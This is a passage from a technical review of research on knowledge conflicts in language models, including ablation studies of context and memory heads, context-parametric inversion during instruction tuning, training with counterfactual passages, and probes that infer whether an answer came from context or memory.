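They then estimated how much a small change in each head's output would change L. They used a similar method to rank the connections, or edges, that carry one component's output to another. They compared the top-ranked items in the raw and instruct versions by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across the two lists. Two lists of ten that share nine items have an overlap of 9/11, or 0.82. They had set the thresholds in advance at 0.6 for a high overlap and 0.3 for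 a low one.

| Model | Top 10 context heads shared | Top 10 memory heads shared | Mean head overlap | Top 50 edges shared | Edge overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9 | 8 | 0.74 | 38 | 0.61 |
| Qwen | 8 | 7 | 0.60 | 28 | 0.39 |
| Gemma | 9 | 9 | 0.82 | 35 | 0.54 |

Most of the important heads were the same before and after tuning. The edges changed more. Their overlap was 0.67 for all three models among the top 10 edges, but between 0.35 and 0.47 among the top 1,000. The edge analysis covers only the terse wording because the method could not align the longer passages.

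A head can correlate with an answer without causing it, so the experimenters also ran ablations. An ablation switches a component off or replaces its output with an average value to show how the model behaves without it. The table shows how CRR changed when they ablated the five strongest heads of each kind.

| Model | Version | CRR before | Without five context heads | Without five memory heads |
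|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Raw | 0.675 | −0.31 | +0.08 |
| Llama | Instruct | 0.263 | −0.10 | +0.04 |
| Qwen | Raw | 0.645 | −0.41 | +0.20 |
| Qwen | Instruct | 0.220 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Gemma | Raw | 0.870 | −0.83 | +0.10 |
| Gemma | Instruct | 0.369 | −0.34 | +0.25 |

Ablating five random heads from the same half of the network changed CRR by 0.03 or less on average. Five context heads therefore account for nearly all of raw Gemma's reliance on the false sentence. The evidence for memory heads is weaker, especially in Llama, where some random sets had as large an effect as the selected heads. The drops were smaller in the instruct models partly because these models rarely followed the context even before ablation.

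Pandere and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning reweights an existing circuit instead of replacing it. They expect tools developed on raw models, such as methods that steer individual heads, to work on the instruct versions too. The claim that the circuit survives has good support. Its main weakness is the comparison with random lists of heads, which is an easy baseline to beat. An instruct model starts from the raw model's weights, so it would share many important heads with the raw model after almost any training. Overlap with a version fine-tuned on something unrelated would be a more informative baseline.

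There is less evidence that the reweighting caused the fall in CRR. The experimenters gave each head a score from −1 (pure memory) to +1 (pure context), and the average moved by only −0.009, +0.003 and −0.046 in the three families. This score is a ratio, so it would miss a head that became stronger or weaker without changing direction. But if stronger memory heads were the main cause, ablating them in the instruct models should restore much of the lost CRR. Ablation restored half of the loss in Gemma, about a third in Qwen and a tenth in Llama. A more direct test would copy the heads' outputs from one version of a model into the other and check whether the second version then behaves more like the first.

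The labels "context head" and "memory head" also depend on the prompt. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025), which introduced ParaConflict, identified the four strongest context heads in Gemma-2b using prompts with terse falsehoods. When the prompts used coherent passages instead, two of the four promoted the model's stored knowledge. A method that steers these heads may therefore work on one kind of document and backfire on another.

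### Why studies disagree

Jeripity Venkata argues that researchers have treated three different situations, or regimes, as one. In the first, the model sees a single contradicting document, and the quality of that document matters most. In the second, the model's own answer is also a factor, for example because the model has already stated it, and the outcome depends on how well the model knows the fact. In the third, the instructions specify which source to use.

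Jeripity Venkata gave five models false sentences about 450 PopQA facts. With the false sentence alone, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer for 99.1% of the facts and GPT-5.5 for 98.4%. These rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0% when the models had already answered the question in an earlier turn, and the models gave the false answer less often for well-known subjects. GPT-5.5 gave it for 94.6% of the least popular third of the facts and 71.0% of the most popular third. Telling GPT-5.5 its earlier answer in the same message as the false sentence had almost no effect.

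Instructions mattered even more. On 100 of the facts, all five models followed the document every time when told to use only the document. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, GPT-5.5 followed the document 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 11.8%, Llama 4 Maverick 50.6% and DeepSeek V3 70.8%. Fine-tuning that makes a model follow instructions better could therefore push it toward context under one prompt and toward memory under another, without changing its stored knowledge.

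The framework helps explain why Longpre and colleagues found models that kept to their stored answers, while Xie and colleagues found models that accepted the context. Both mostly tested the first regime, but with documents of different quality. Jeripity Venkata did not vary document quality, however, so this explanation relies on comparing studies that also used different models. Longpre and colleagues had fine-tuned theirs on the dataset used to build the test. One of these models had a memorization ratio of 29.5% on questions from the training set, but only 1.5% on development questions whose answers did not occur in that set. Some of its reliance on stored answers was thus specific to what it had just learned, which suggests testing conflicts on facts both inside and outside the fine-tuning data.

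The number of passages also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports memorization ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions for a model trained to read many retrieved passages at once. Jeripity Venkata attributes this to the amount of evidence in the passages, which outweighs what the model has memorized.

The regimes do not explain all of the variation, because the small instruct models that Pandere and colleagues tested also saw a single false sentence but followed it on only 22–37% of prompts, while Claude and GPT-5.5 nearly always did. The models differ greatly in size. The larger ones also received a question in their normal chat format, whereas the small ones had to complete a sentence.

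Results on instruction tuning itself also conflict. Fouilhé and colleagues compared raw and further-trained versions of newer models, using short false statements:

| Further-trained version | Average change in memory answers, in points |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 | −12.7 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct | +20.9 |
| Ministral-3 Reasoning | −5.0 |

Some individual changes were much larger than the averages. On book authors, the share of memory answers fell by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and rose by 61.6 points in the instruct version of Ministral-3-8B. The Qwen3 result is the opposite of what Pandere and colleagues found for Qwen-2.5. The two generations may well behave differently, but the studies also used different prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues ended their prompts with a question, while Pandere and colleagues ended theirs with an unfinished sentence. When Fouilhé and colleagues tried unfinished sentences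 about capital cities, the share of memory answers from the further-trained Qwen3-14B rose from 0.0% to 71.0%. It is therefore unsafe to conclude that instruction tuning moves models toward memory in general.

### False documents and ordinary retrieval

Conflict tests give clear results because they use documents that contradict what the model knows, but a retrieval system should seldom return such documents. Most retrieved documents agree with the model, add facts it lacks, or correct its errors.

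In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) tested the last of these cases. They asked models questions without documents, kept the wrong answers that a real document contradicted, and asked again with that document. One model, for example, answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but according to the document it was cholera. Across six datasets, Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B repeated their error in only 0.1–6.2% of cases. They were more likely to repeat it if the wrong answer also appeared in the document.

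These models did not always answer correctly from the document, though. Llama2-7B gave the right answer in 77.0% of cases on average and switched to a different wrong answer in 21.3%. A test that counts only memory answers would miss these errors, which fine-tuning could make more or less common without changing how often the model relies on memory.

Resisting the context can also be the right behaviour. Sun and colleagues gave models the same conflicts in tasks that called for different sources. When the task was to answer from its own knowledge, GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 71.8% with an implausible one and 33.7% with a plausible contradicting one. A higher CRR would be a fault in this task. When the task was to answer from the passage alone, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with agreeing ones, so a higher CRR would be an improvement.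 The terse falsehoods in the instruction-tuning study came with no instruction about which source to trust, so it is unclear whether a fall in CRR on them is good or bad.

An older study, *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024), compared raw and instruct models using ordinary retrieval instead of planted falsehoods. It tested Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon models with seven or eight billion weights. Each model received between one and ten Wikipedia passages and had to extract the answer or reply "NO-RES" if the passages did not contain it. Raw models were more accurate by 20% on average.

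Part of the raw models' lead came from stored knowledge. When the passages lacked the answer, the raw version of Llama 2 seldom replied "NO-RES" as instructed and often gave the correct answer. The chat version refused more often, but with one passage it still did so in only 30% of these cases. When the experimenters removed the instruction to refuse, the chat version recalled more answers than before but still fewer than the raw version, and raw models remained more accurate.

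Format also affected the scores. On Natural Questions, with one passage supplied per question, the chat version of Llama 2 scored 16.1% without its usual chat formatting and 3.4% with it, because its wordy replies exceeded the 15-token limit. Such a gap is little evidence of which source the model used.

This study's results are compatible with those of Pandere and colleagues, although the raw models relied more on memory in the retrieval study and more on context in the conflict test. A model can repeat whatever answer the prompt contains and recall one when the prompt contains none. An instruct model can reject a false answer in the prompt and also decline to supply a missing one. A single measure of reliance on context would hide these differences, so a comparison before and after fine-tuning needs both prompts whose documents lack the answer and prompts whose documents contradict it.

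## How training data moves a model toward memory or toward context

Comparing a model only before and after fine-tuning can miss changes in between. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three pretrained models (Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B) on instructions and tested them every 50 training steps with contexts that contradicted their stored knowledge. The models gave the context's answer more often at first, then less often as training continued. Goyal and colleagues call this pattern context-parametric inversion and attribute it to training examples that a model can answer without the context. The models date from 2023, but later work has used this explanation to choose training data.

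### Reliance on context rises, then falls

The training data came from three public instruction datasets, TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. Training lasted up to two epochs (passes through the data), mostly with LoRA adapters, though updating all the weights gave the same pattern. The team wrote new conflict tests because automatic name replacement had left some earlier ones incoherent:

- **Biographies** of 500 real people, in which a program swaps names. One passage credits Enrico Fermi with the *Mona Lisa*.
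- **World facts**, with 400 questions about counterfactual passages that ChatGPT wrote. One passage moves the capital of Afghanistan from Kabul to Herat.
- **Quotations**, which ask the model to end a familiar saying with the wrong word, such as "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Here the contradiction is in the user's request, so this tests obedience to an instruction more than reliance on a document.

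As Llama2-7B trained on TULU, the share of its conflict-test answers that followed the context rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. On the world facts alone, it rose from 40% to almost 90% before declining. The model's average score on four standard benchmarks kept improving long after the decline began. One of those benchmarks, SQuAD, consists of questions about passages that contain the answers, so a developer who tracked only ordinary reading comprehension could miss the decline. Adding an instruction to answer only from the context did not prevent it.

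### Which training examples cause the fall

To check whether the models had simply learned more facts that contradict the tests, Goyal and colleagues wrote another test on capital cities and removed every Alpaca example that mentioned a country or its capital, about 5% of the data. Llama2-7B's reliance on context still rose and then fell, so the change extended to facts that the training data did not cover.

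A shortage of training examples with a context does not seem to fully explain the fall. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples include a context, but the fall persisted when the team trained on those alone. It also occurred when the team trained on SQuAD, where every passage contains the answer word for word.

The important difference between training examples was whether the model needed the context to predict the answer. An example is context-critical if the model cannot predict the answer without the context, as when it is asked to rank players using a table of scores. An overview of Lionel Messi's career adds little when the question is which country he plays for, because the model can probably answer from memory.

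To separate the two kinds, Goyal and colleagues hid the context and measured the perplexity of the desired answer. For an answer of T tokens, perplexity is

exp(−(1/T) × sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens)

Perplexity equals 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 4 if it gives each one a probability of a quarter. Removing the 25% of Alpaca examples with the lowest perplexity almost stopped the fall. The same filter stopped it on SQuAD.

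Having less data probably does not explain this result, since training on only the 30% of Alpaca examples with a context had not stopped the fall. Removing a random 25% of the examples would have tested this more directly. The model trained on the filtered Alpaca data also scored lower on the standard benchmarks than the one trained on all of it.

A model can have low perplexity on an answer without knowing the fact. During training, it predicts each token given the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. Suppose the context names a country and the task is to list its five top goalscorers. Once the first name is visible, the model can guess the country and recall the other four names without using the context again. Training on such an example rewards recall, even though the model would need to read the country's name in the context to answer a user's question.

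*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) explains the problem differently. It reports that context-dependent instructions are rare in three instruction datasets, and argues that models therefore learn to give less weight to the user's text. It proposes adding a special marker to context-dependent examples during training. When the marker was also in the prompt at test time, models performed better on tasks that require the context. This explanation fits the filtering results if the shortage is of examples that depend on their context, not just examples that include one.

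### Why the fall comes after the rise

Goyal and colleagues explain the order of events with a transformer that has one layer and one attention head. Its input has three tokens: a context c, a subject s and a relation r, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The model then scores every possible next token:

z = σ_c v(c) + σ_s v(s) + σ_r v(r)

Here v(c), v(s) and v(r) are the lists of scores contributed by the context, subject and relation tokens. The attention weights σ_c, σ_s and σ_r are positive and add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average of the three lists. v(s) contains what the model memorised about the subject.

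In a knowledge conflict, the context votes for one answer and the subject for another. Goyal and colleagues measure the outcome as

M_C = p(context's answer) / [p(context's answer) + p(memory's answer)]

Suppose the context token puts Herat 4 points ahead of Kabul, the subject token "Afghanistan" puts Kabul 6 points ahead of Herat, and the relation gets no attention. These numbers are made up to show the effect:

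| Attention to context | Attention to subject | Herat's lead over Kabul | M_C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 − 3.00 = −1.00 | 0.27 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 2.60 − 2.10 = 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 0.52 | 0.48 | 2.08 − 2.88 = −0.80 | 0.31 |

A modest shift in attention reverses the answer twice, while the model's knowledge of Afghanistan stays the same.

Training produces such shifts because examples that the model gets wrong have the largest influence on the weights. At the start, these are the context-critical examples. The model can't answer them from the subject alone, so it can improve only by attending to the context. Once it has learned to do that, they have little further influence, and the examples it can answer from memory have more. For these examples, attending to either the subject or the context raises the score of the correct answer, but attending to the subject raises it more. The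 model can therefore reduce its remaining error by attending more to the subject. This does no harm during training, where both sources agree, but in a conflict test it makes the model give the memorised answer again.

The proof covers only two training steps. It shows that M_C is higher after the first step than before it, and lower again after the second. It assumes that:

- only the attention weights change, while the votes stay fixed;
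- the model starts with equal attention to the context and the subject, and none to the relation;
- there are at least as many context-critical examples as examples it can answer from memory;
- for facts the model knows, the subject's vote is stronger than the context's;
- the learning rate has a suitable value.

That last assumption matters because the proof relies on a first step large enough to shift attention on the context-critical examples almost entirely to the context. Those examples then lose influence because their attention can shift little further, whether or not the model answers them correctly. So the proof supports the general idea, but through a slightly different mechanism from the one in the verbal explanation.

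Average attention to the context in Llama2-7B also rose and then fell during training on Alpaca. Goyal and colleagues do not draw a causal conclusion from this, because information from the context spreads into the representations of other tokens in a deep network.

Training can also change which examples are context-critical, meaning that the model needs the supplied context to answer them. Each step on such an example strengthens the link between its subject and its answer, so the model gradually becomes able to answer it from memory. A company that fine-tunes a model for several epochs on questions about its own manuals may start with context-critical data and have none left by the end. Measuring the perplexity of the answers without the manuals after each epoch would show whether this is happening.

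Goyal and colleagues tried to limit this effect by training only the query and key matrices, which control attention. The model then followed the context more often on the world facts, but not on the biographies or quotations. Training only these matrices could also lower the model's benchmark scores.

### The verdict depends on the checkpoint

Llama2-7B ended its training on TULU about 25 points below its peak but about 5 points above its starting value. The model therefore moved slightly toward context if measured from the start of training, but far toward memory if measured from the checkpoint at the peak. The theory does not predict the overall direction, since it does not compare M_C after the second step with M_C at the start.

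The starting value of 30% may also be misleadingly low. The tests used the prompt format of each instruction dataset, which the raw model had not yet been trained on. Any response that wasn't an answer counted as a failure to follow the context. Part of the early rise could therefore come from the model learning to answer questions in that format.

Another weakness of the scoring is that it only checks whether an answer appears somewhere in the output, so "Kabul, although the passage says Herat" would count as both a context answer and a memory answer. This can happen often. Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Context-DPO*, gave Llama3-8B altered passages for Natural Questions and found the substituted answer in 60.7% of its responses and the original answer in 69.5%. These add up to 130.2%, so at least 30.2% of the responses contained both.

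For their own dataset, Bi and colleagues used a stricter rule. A response does not count as following the context if it rejects the context's answer or also mentions the original one. This rule has the opposite bias, because a response that correctly reports the passage's claim and then calls it false counts only as a memory answer. Counting responses with both answers as a separate class would avoid both problems.

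Some of the test passages are also ambiguous. In one, Afghanistan's government moves the capital to Herat after an earthquake in 2030, but the question asks for the capital in the present tense, so a careful reader could answer Kabul. Another passage first describes Iraq's invasion of Kuwait as the recognised trigger of the Gulf War, then states that Iraq invaded Qatar, so both answers are in the context. If many of the 400 questions have such flaws, some of the decline could come from models reading more critically.

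### Training with and without documents

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, compared models that differed only in whether their training examples included documents. They fine-tuned three raw models on about 29,000 examples for three epochs. They trained one version of each model with a relevant passage placed before each response sentence that the passage supported, and the other with the same instructions and responses but no passages. They tested both versions on eleven datasets, with documents supplied.

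The table shows accuracy in percent. The conflict questions are a version of Natural Questions with altered passages.

| Starting model | Average, trained without context | Average, trained with context | Conflict questions, trained without | Conflict questions, trained with | Where training with context did worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9 | 59.2 | 54.1 | 75.1 | T-REx (60.2 against 69.8), SWDE (81.0 against 82.3) |
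| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7 | 61.5 | 60.7 | 72.3 | Natural Questions (46.2 against 48.0) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 60.2 | 66.5 | 58.2 | 71.0 | HotpotQA (54.2 against 60.0), SQuAD (60.5 against 62.7) |

Training with context gave better results in 28 of the 33 comparisons. The gain was larger on conflict questions (about 15 points on average) than on the dataset average (5.5 points), as one would expect if the training mainly changed which source the model used. The five losses have no obvious pattern, and the largest, on T-REx, appeared only with Llama 2. In LoRA runs with Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion weights, the average gain was again about 5 points.

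The benefit also depended on which tokens the models learned to predict. In the main experiment, the training objective covered only the response, so the models had no direct reason to memorise the passages. Lee and colleagues also trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to predict the passages themselves:

| Training of Llama 3.1 8B | Average of 11 datasets | Conflict questions |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 57.7 | 60.7 |
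| Passages in the prompt, objective covers the response only | 61.2 | 72.1 |
| Passages in the prompt, objective covers passages too | 50.3 | 33.6 |
| Passages within the response, objective covers the response only | 61.5 | 72.3 |
| Passages within the response, objective covers passages too | 55.9 | 47.0 |

Models trained to predict the passages did worse when given documents than the model that had seen none in training. Lee and colleagues suggest that these models stored the passages in their weights instead of learning to use them. Consistent with this, models trained to predict only the response did no better than the passage-trained models when answering without documents, and sometimes did worse. A report that a team "trained with context" therefore omits whether the model was trained to predict the passages or only the response, which can reverse the result.

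### What changed inside the models

Lee and colleagues recorded which part of the input received the most attention for each token of an answer to Natural Questions. The supplied context received the most attention for 60.6% of tokens in the model trained with context, compared with 23.6% in the other model, which attended most to its own earlier output.

They also ran each model with and without the document and measured the cosine similarity between its internal states in the two runs (the maximum is 1). The similarity averaged 0.83 for the model trained without context and 0.55 for the one trained with it, so the document changed the context-trained model's internal states much more. This is consistent with greater use of the document, but any added text might have a similar effect on a model that has learned to expect passages. Repeating the measurement with an irrelevant document would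 help separate these explanations.

More direct evidence comes from an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained four models on either true or false answers, with or without supporting passages. GPT-4o replaced the answers in the training data with plausible false ones and wrote a supporting passage of about 100 words for each. Lee and colleagues tested each model on about 1,000 facts, asking for the original and the false version, both with and without a passage.

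The model trained on false answers without passages forgot more of the original facts and memorised more of the false ones than the model trained on the same answers with supporting passages. Whenever the test prompt included a passage, true or false, the models trained with passages were more accurate. These results make sense if a model stores a fact mainly when the fact is missing from its input. When the passage is present, the model can predict the answer by copying, which leaves less error to drive memorisation.

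All of these results compare two fine-tuned models with each other. The tables contain no scores for the models before fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether training with context moved a model toward context, training without it moved a model toward memory, or both. Both models could even have moved in the same direction by different amounts. The results are therefore compatible with context-parametric inversion, since a model trained with context could rely on context more at first, then less, and still end up relying on it more than a model trained without it.

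Many systems need both memory and context, so Lee and colleagues also varied the share of training examples with passages while keeping the total number of examples constant. A half-and-half mixture gave the best balance between questions with and without documents. Using two separate models, one for questions with documents and one for questions without, did slightly better, averaging 56.7 compared with 55.6 for the best single model.

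### Training on false documents

Training on examples that contradict memory should reduce a model's attention to the subject, if examples that agree with memory restore it. Goyal and colleagues tested this by adding passages to the training data with names substituted in the style of Longpre and colleagues. In the one-layer model, the input becomes "Chiang Mai, Thailand, capital" and the correct response becomes "Chiang Mai", so attending to the subject, Thailand, now increases the error.

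When the added examples amounted to 10% of Alpaca, the model followed the context noticeably more often on the biographies, which like them use swapped names, but not on the quotations. On TULU, where they amounted to only 1%, the rate at which the model followed the context continued to fall.

On Alpaca, the added counterfactual examples also lowered accuracy on SQuAD from 76% to 62%. Goyal and colleagues suggest that counterfactual training discourages answers that agree with known facts, and SQuAD passages usually support such answers. But a model that had learned to answer from the passage should do well on SQuAD, where the passage always contains the answer. Perhaps the model learned to avoid its remembered answer instead. It may also have picked up a style of answering that the SQuAD scoring penalised.

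Later work used much more counterfactual data. Bi and colleagues built ConFiQA, a dataset of 18,000 questions, from facts about popular subjects that models are likely to know. GPT-4 wrote a true passage for each fact, and software replaced the key names and their variants. In one example, the footballer Bobby Moore becomes a citizen of the United States, whose president is Željko Komšić, and the model has to name the head of state of Moore's country. A third of the questions need one fact, a third need a chain of facts with one changed, and a third need a chain with every fact changed.

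They trained models on pairs of answers, one from the passage (f) and one from memory (m), using direct preference optimization (DPO). Its loss for a pair is

−log σ(β × [log(π(f)/π₀(f)) − log(π(m)/π₀(m))])

where π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under the starting model, σ the logistic function, and β a constant that controls how far the model may move. The loss falls when f becomes more likely relative to m than it was at the start. Ordinary fine-tuning only raises the probability of f.

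On the one-fact questions, DPO raised the rate of context answers from 61.5% to 92.3% for Llama2-7B and from 24.0% to 74.3% for Qwen2-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same passage-based answers raised the rate by at most 1.7 percentage points for each of four models. Bi and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning does not teach models to answer from context.

*Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) casts doubt on that conclusion. The study trained models with several methods on the same part of ConFiQA, citing the work on context-parametric inversion as its reason for using counterfactual data. One variant of the study's method removed irrelevant statements from the passages, then trained with only the ordinary objective. This raised Llama-3.1-8B's exact matches with the expected answer on one-fact questions from 49.0% to 86.4%. Removing those statements may explain some of the gain,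 but probably not most of it. The ordinary fine-tuning in the earlier study may have been too light to change the models.

The same study also measures how far the effect of DPO carries over to other tests. The table gives the percentage of exact matches before and after DPO training on ConFiQA. FaithEval is a separate test of faithfulness to context, and this version of SQuAD includes factual conflicts.

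| Model | ConFiQA, one fact | ConFiQA, several false facts | FaithEval | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 → 76.7 | 22.5 → 67.7 | 53.1 → 53.7 | 46.0 → 45.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2 → 63.9 | 50.2 → 50.1 | 23.8 → 24.0 | 44.9 → 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.0 → 52.7 | 12.5 → 28.3 | 37.7 → 31.8 | 37.5 → 37.6 |

Llama and Mistral improved considerably on new questions of the kind they were trained on, but hardly at all elsewhere, and Mistral got worse on FaithEval. Goyal and colleagues found similarly narrow gains. Qwen3-8B barely changed on any test, which suggests that the training had almost no effect on it. Such a null result is weak evidence about whether the data could move a model toward context.

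Bi and colleagues report that their training did not damage the models' knowledge, because scores on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, changed by no more than about two points. But TruthfulQA doesn't supply documents, so it could not have detected the kind of harm that appeared on SQuAD, where the model had a truthful passage to read.

Training on context can also weaken other abilities. *Dancing in Chains* (2024) found that fine-tuning Vicuna-7B on context-dependent tasks made it more faithful to the context but reduced its instruction-following scores by 37.9%. Shorter answers explained only part of the drop, since scores also fell considerably among answers whose length stayed about the same.

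### Why the studies point in different directions

Training data explains much of the disagreement. Models move toward context when predicting the response requires it, as in ConFiQA and Lee and colleagues' response-only training. They move back toward memory when the documents repeat information the model has already stored, or when the training objective rewards memorising the documents. In the electronics study, the relevance of the training documents affected whether a model also copied from the wrong ones.

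The starting checkpoint and the wording of the test are harder to separate, because the wording affects how well the starting model does. Goyal and colleagues' raw Llama2-7B began at about 30%, but the raw models that Pandere and colleagues tested followed a short false statement on 65–87% of prompts. Those prompts asked for sentence completions, which suit a raw model better than an unfamiliar instruction format does. Because reliance on context started so high, it had more room to fall than to rise. The same fine-tuning could therefore look like a move toward context in the first test and toward memory in the second.

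The two studies also stopped at different points in training. Goyal and colleagues followed only supervised fine-tuning on example responses, but developers often add preference training and reinforcement learning before releasing an instruct model. *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models after each of these three stages, and at steps within the first two. The intermediate checkpoints needed to compare steps were not public, so the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B themselves. Comparing only released models would miss a peak like the one in Llama2-7B, which came early in supervised training.

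## Reading the source from internal states and from the model's own report

The tests so far use only the text a model writes, with or without changes to its context. But a model may compute the same answer, such as "Paris", differently depending on whether it read the answer in the context or recalled it. Researchers have looked for that difference in the model's internal states, and have also asked models where their answers came from. Nearly all of this work studies one fixed model at a time, so its usefulness for detecting the effects of fine-tuning depends on whether the same tool gives comparable results after the weights change.

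### Training a probe on answers with only one possible source

A probe needs training examples for which the source of the answer is known. Brink and colleagues produced them by making one of the two sources unavailable. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o-mini select up to three names from each passage. They then tested whether the model knew each name, using their three prompt formats: a plain question, a dialogue in which one speaker has forgotten the name, and the passage itself, cut off just before the name.

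Each name then went into one of two kinds of prompt:

- **Recall:** if the model knew the name, GPT-4o-mini removed every mention of it from the passage.
- **Reading:** if the model did not know the name, it stayed in the passage. GPT-4o-mini removed a different name instead, so that traces of editing would not distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

Both kinds of passage end with an unfinished sentence such as "The [description] is called". One passage, for example, describes the Battle of Evesham in 1265, when Henry III was king. If the model can already name the king, the passage omits his name and the model has to recall it. Otherwise, the passage includes the name and the model has to take it from there.

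The resulting dataset, AttriWiki, contains between 24,000 and 27,000 prompts for each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B). As a model completed each prompt, the experimenters recorded its hidden states, the vectors that its layers compute for a token. They did this for the first token of the response and for the last token of the name. The simplest probe uses only the final layer:

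p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a vector of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The output p is the estimated probability that the model recalled the name. A second version replaces h with a weighted average of the states from all layers and learns those weights too. A third passes that average through a small neural network.

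The table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, on passages from articles that were not used to train the probes. Each range covers the three models.

| Probe | First token of the response | Last token of the name |
|---|---|---|
| Final layer only | 0.835–0.844 | 0.854–0.904 |
| Weighted average of layers | 0.912–0.922 | 0.935–0.958 |
| Weighted average and small network | 0.922–0.933 | 0.949–0.961 |

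Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored 0.65–0.67. They beat guessing because passages containing well-known names tend to use different vocabulary from passages containing obscure ones. Part of a probe's score may come from these differences in topic, but the hidden states clearly contain much more information than the passage text.

### What the probe detects

The two kinds of prompt differ in more than the source of the answer. Every reading prompt contains a name that the model cannot recall from its stored knowledge, while every recall prompt omits a name that it can. A probe could therefore score well by detecting a repeated name or a familiar fact.

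Brink and colleagues first applied the averaging probe to two other datasets. It labelled 92–99% of answers correctly on SQuAD questions that the models could answer only with the passage, and 96–99% on WebQuestions, which has no passages. But a classifier that detected only whether the prompt contained a passage would also have scored well on both.

Their other tests are more informative. They paired SQuAD questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages. The probe still attributed 92% of the answers to memory, so it detects more than the presence of a passage. When the unrelated passage happened to contain the answer, probing accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 72.4% with the averaging probe and 54.1% with the small network. The network had evidently learned mostly to detect repetition. The experimenters did not check that these passages were irrelevant, so the model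 may have taken some of the answers from them.

For questions the model could answer from either source, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context. The model knew every fact in this test, so the probe can't simply be detecting known facts. The figure could still be wrong, because a relevant passage may change the hidden states even when the model recalls the answer, and the training data did not include this case. There is also no independent record of the true source to check the result against.

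The probe's accuracy also depends on the subject matter. On conflicts between a false statement and the model's memory, its macro-F1 was 0.77–0.81, higher than that of an earlier probe trained on such conflicts. But for Mistral, macro-F1 was only 0.37 on facts about companies and their products, a subject that AttriWiki hardly covers. A company that wants to test a model on its own manuals would probably need to train a probe on similar text.

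Brink and colleagues also found that wrong answers were more likely when the probe's label didn't match the source the question required. The risk was up to about 70% higher when the question required memory but the probe indicated that the model had used an irrelevant passage, and about 30% higher when the question required the passage but the probe indicated memory. These are correlations with the probe's labels, which may be less reliable on wrong answers.

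### Comparing states with and without the document

The method that Yu and colleagues proposed in May 2026 runs the model twice, with and without a passage, and measures how the hidden state changes. For each layer, the score is

s = (h_c − h_0) · v

where h_c is the hidden state of the last token with the passage, h_0 is the state without it, and v is a vector of length 1. The direction of v is the one along which the differences between the two states vary most, estimated from 100 passages. Each layer thus contributes a single number, and a logistic regression combines the numbers from 10 to 23 layers.

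This regression predicts whether the passage was probably in the model's training data, not which source the model used for an answer. Yu and colleagues explain that a model can read a passage it saw in training, and can also recall related facts when given a passage it has never seen. Detecting earlier exposure therefore shows at most that the model could have used memory.

The experiment used nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models and 250 Wikipedia passages, half from before March 2017 and half from after February 2018. It treated the older half as training data and the newer half as unseen. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen passage from one group gets a higher score than one from the other group, so guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.71 and 0.95 across the nine models, compared with 0.55 to 0.60 for methods based on how predictable a passage's text is to the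 model.

The dates are a weak basis for these labels. Wikipedia is a common source of training data, and the models are from 2024, so they may have been trained on many of the newer passages too. The regression may have detected the passages' age or topic. Matching the two groups more closely by topic changed the AUC by no more than 0.06 in three models, so broad differences in topic probably don't explain the result, but age still could.

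Four of the models appear in both a raw and an instruct version:

| Model | AUC, raw | AUC, instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.778 | 0.708 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.869 | 0.799 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.784 | 0.869 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.840 | 0.951 |

AUC measures how well a regression, fitted separately to each model, separates the two groups of passages. It doesn't measure how much the model relies on either source, so these results don't establish that instruction tuning moved the Qwen models toward memory and the other two toward context. The result also depends heavily on which layers the regression uses. Using all 32 layers instead of 12 raised the raw Llama model's AUC from 0.778 to 0.957, a bigger change than the difference between any raw model and its instruct version.

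### A second paper with verified training data

In October 2026, Yu and colleagues published another paper under nearly the same title, this time with labels based on the actual order of the training data. For the Pythia models, researchers can determine which documents a checkpoint had been trained on and which came later. Across five Pythia checkpoints with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, the AUC was between 0.505 and 0.510, no better than guessing. It was 0.508 for OLMo-2-7B, but that test could reliably detect only an AUC of about 0.57 or higher.

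The October paper therefore describes the earlier labels as based on dates rather than verified exposure. The failure on Pythia doesn't prove that the earlier signal came only from the age of the passages, because the two sets of results come from different models. But it does make the high scores from May poor evidence that the method can detect whether a model trained on a document.

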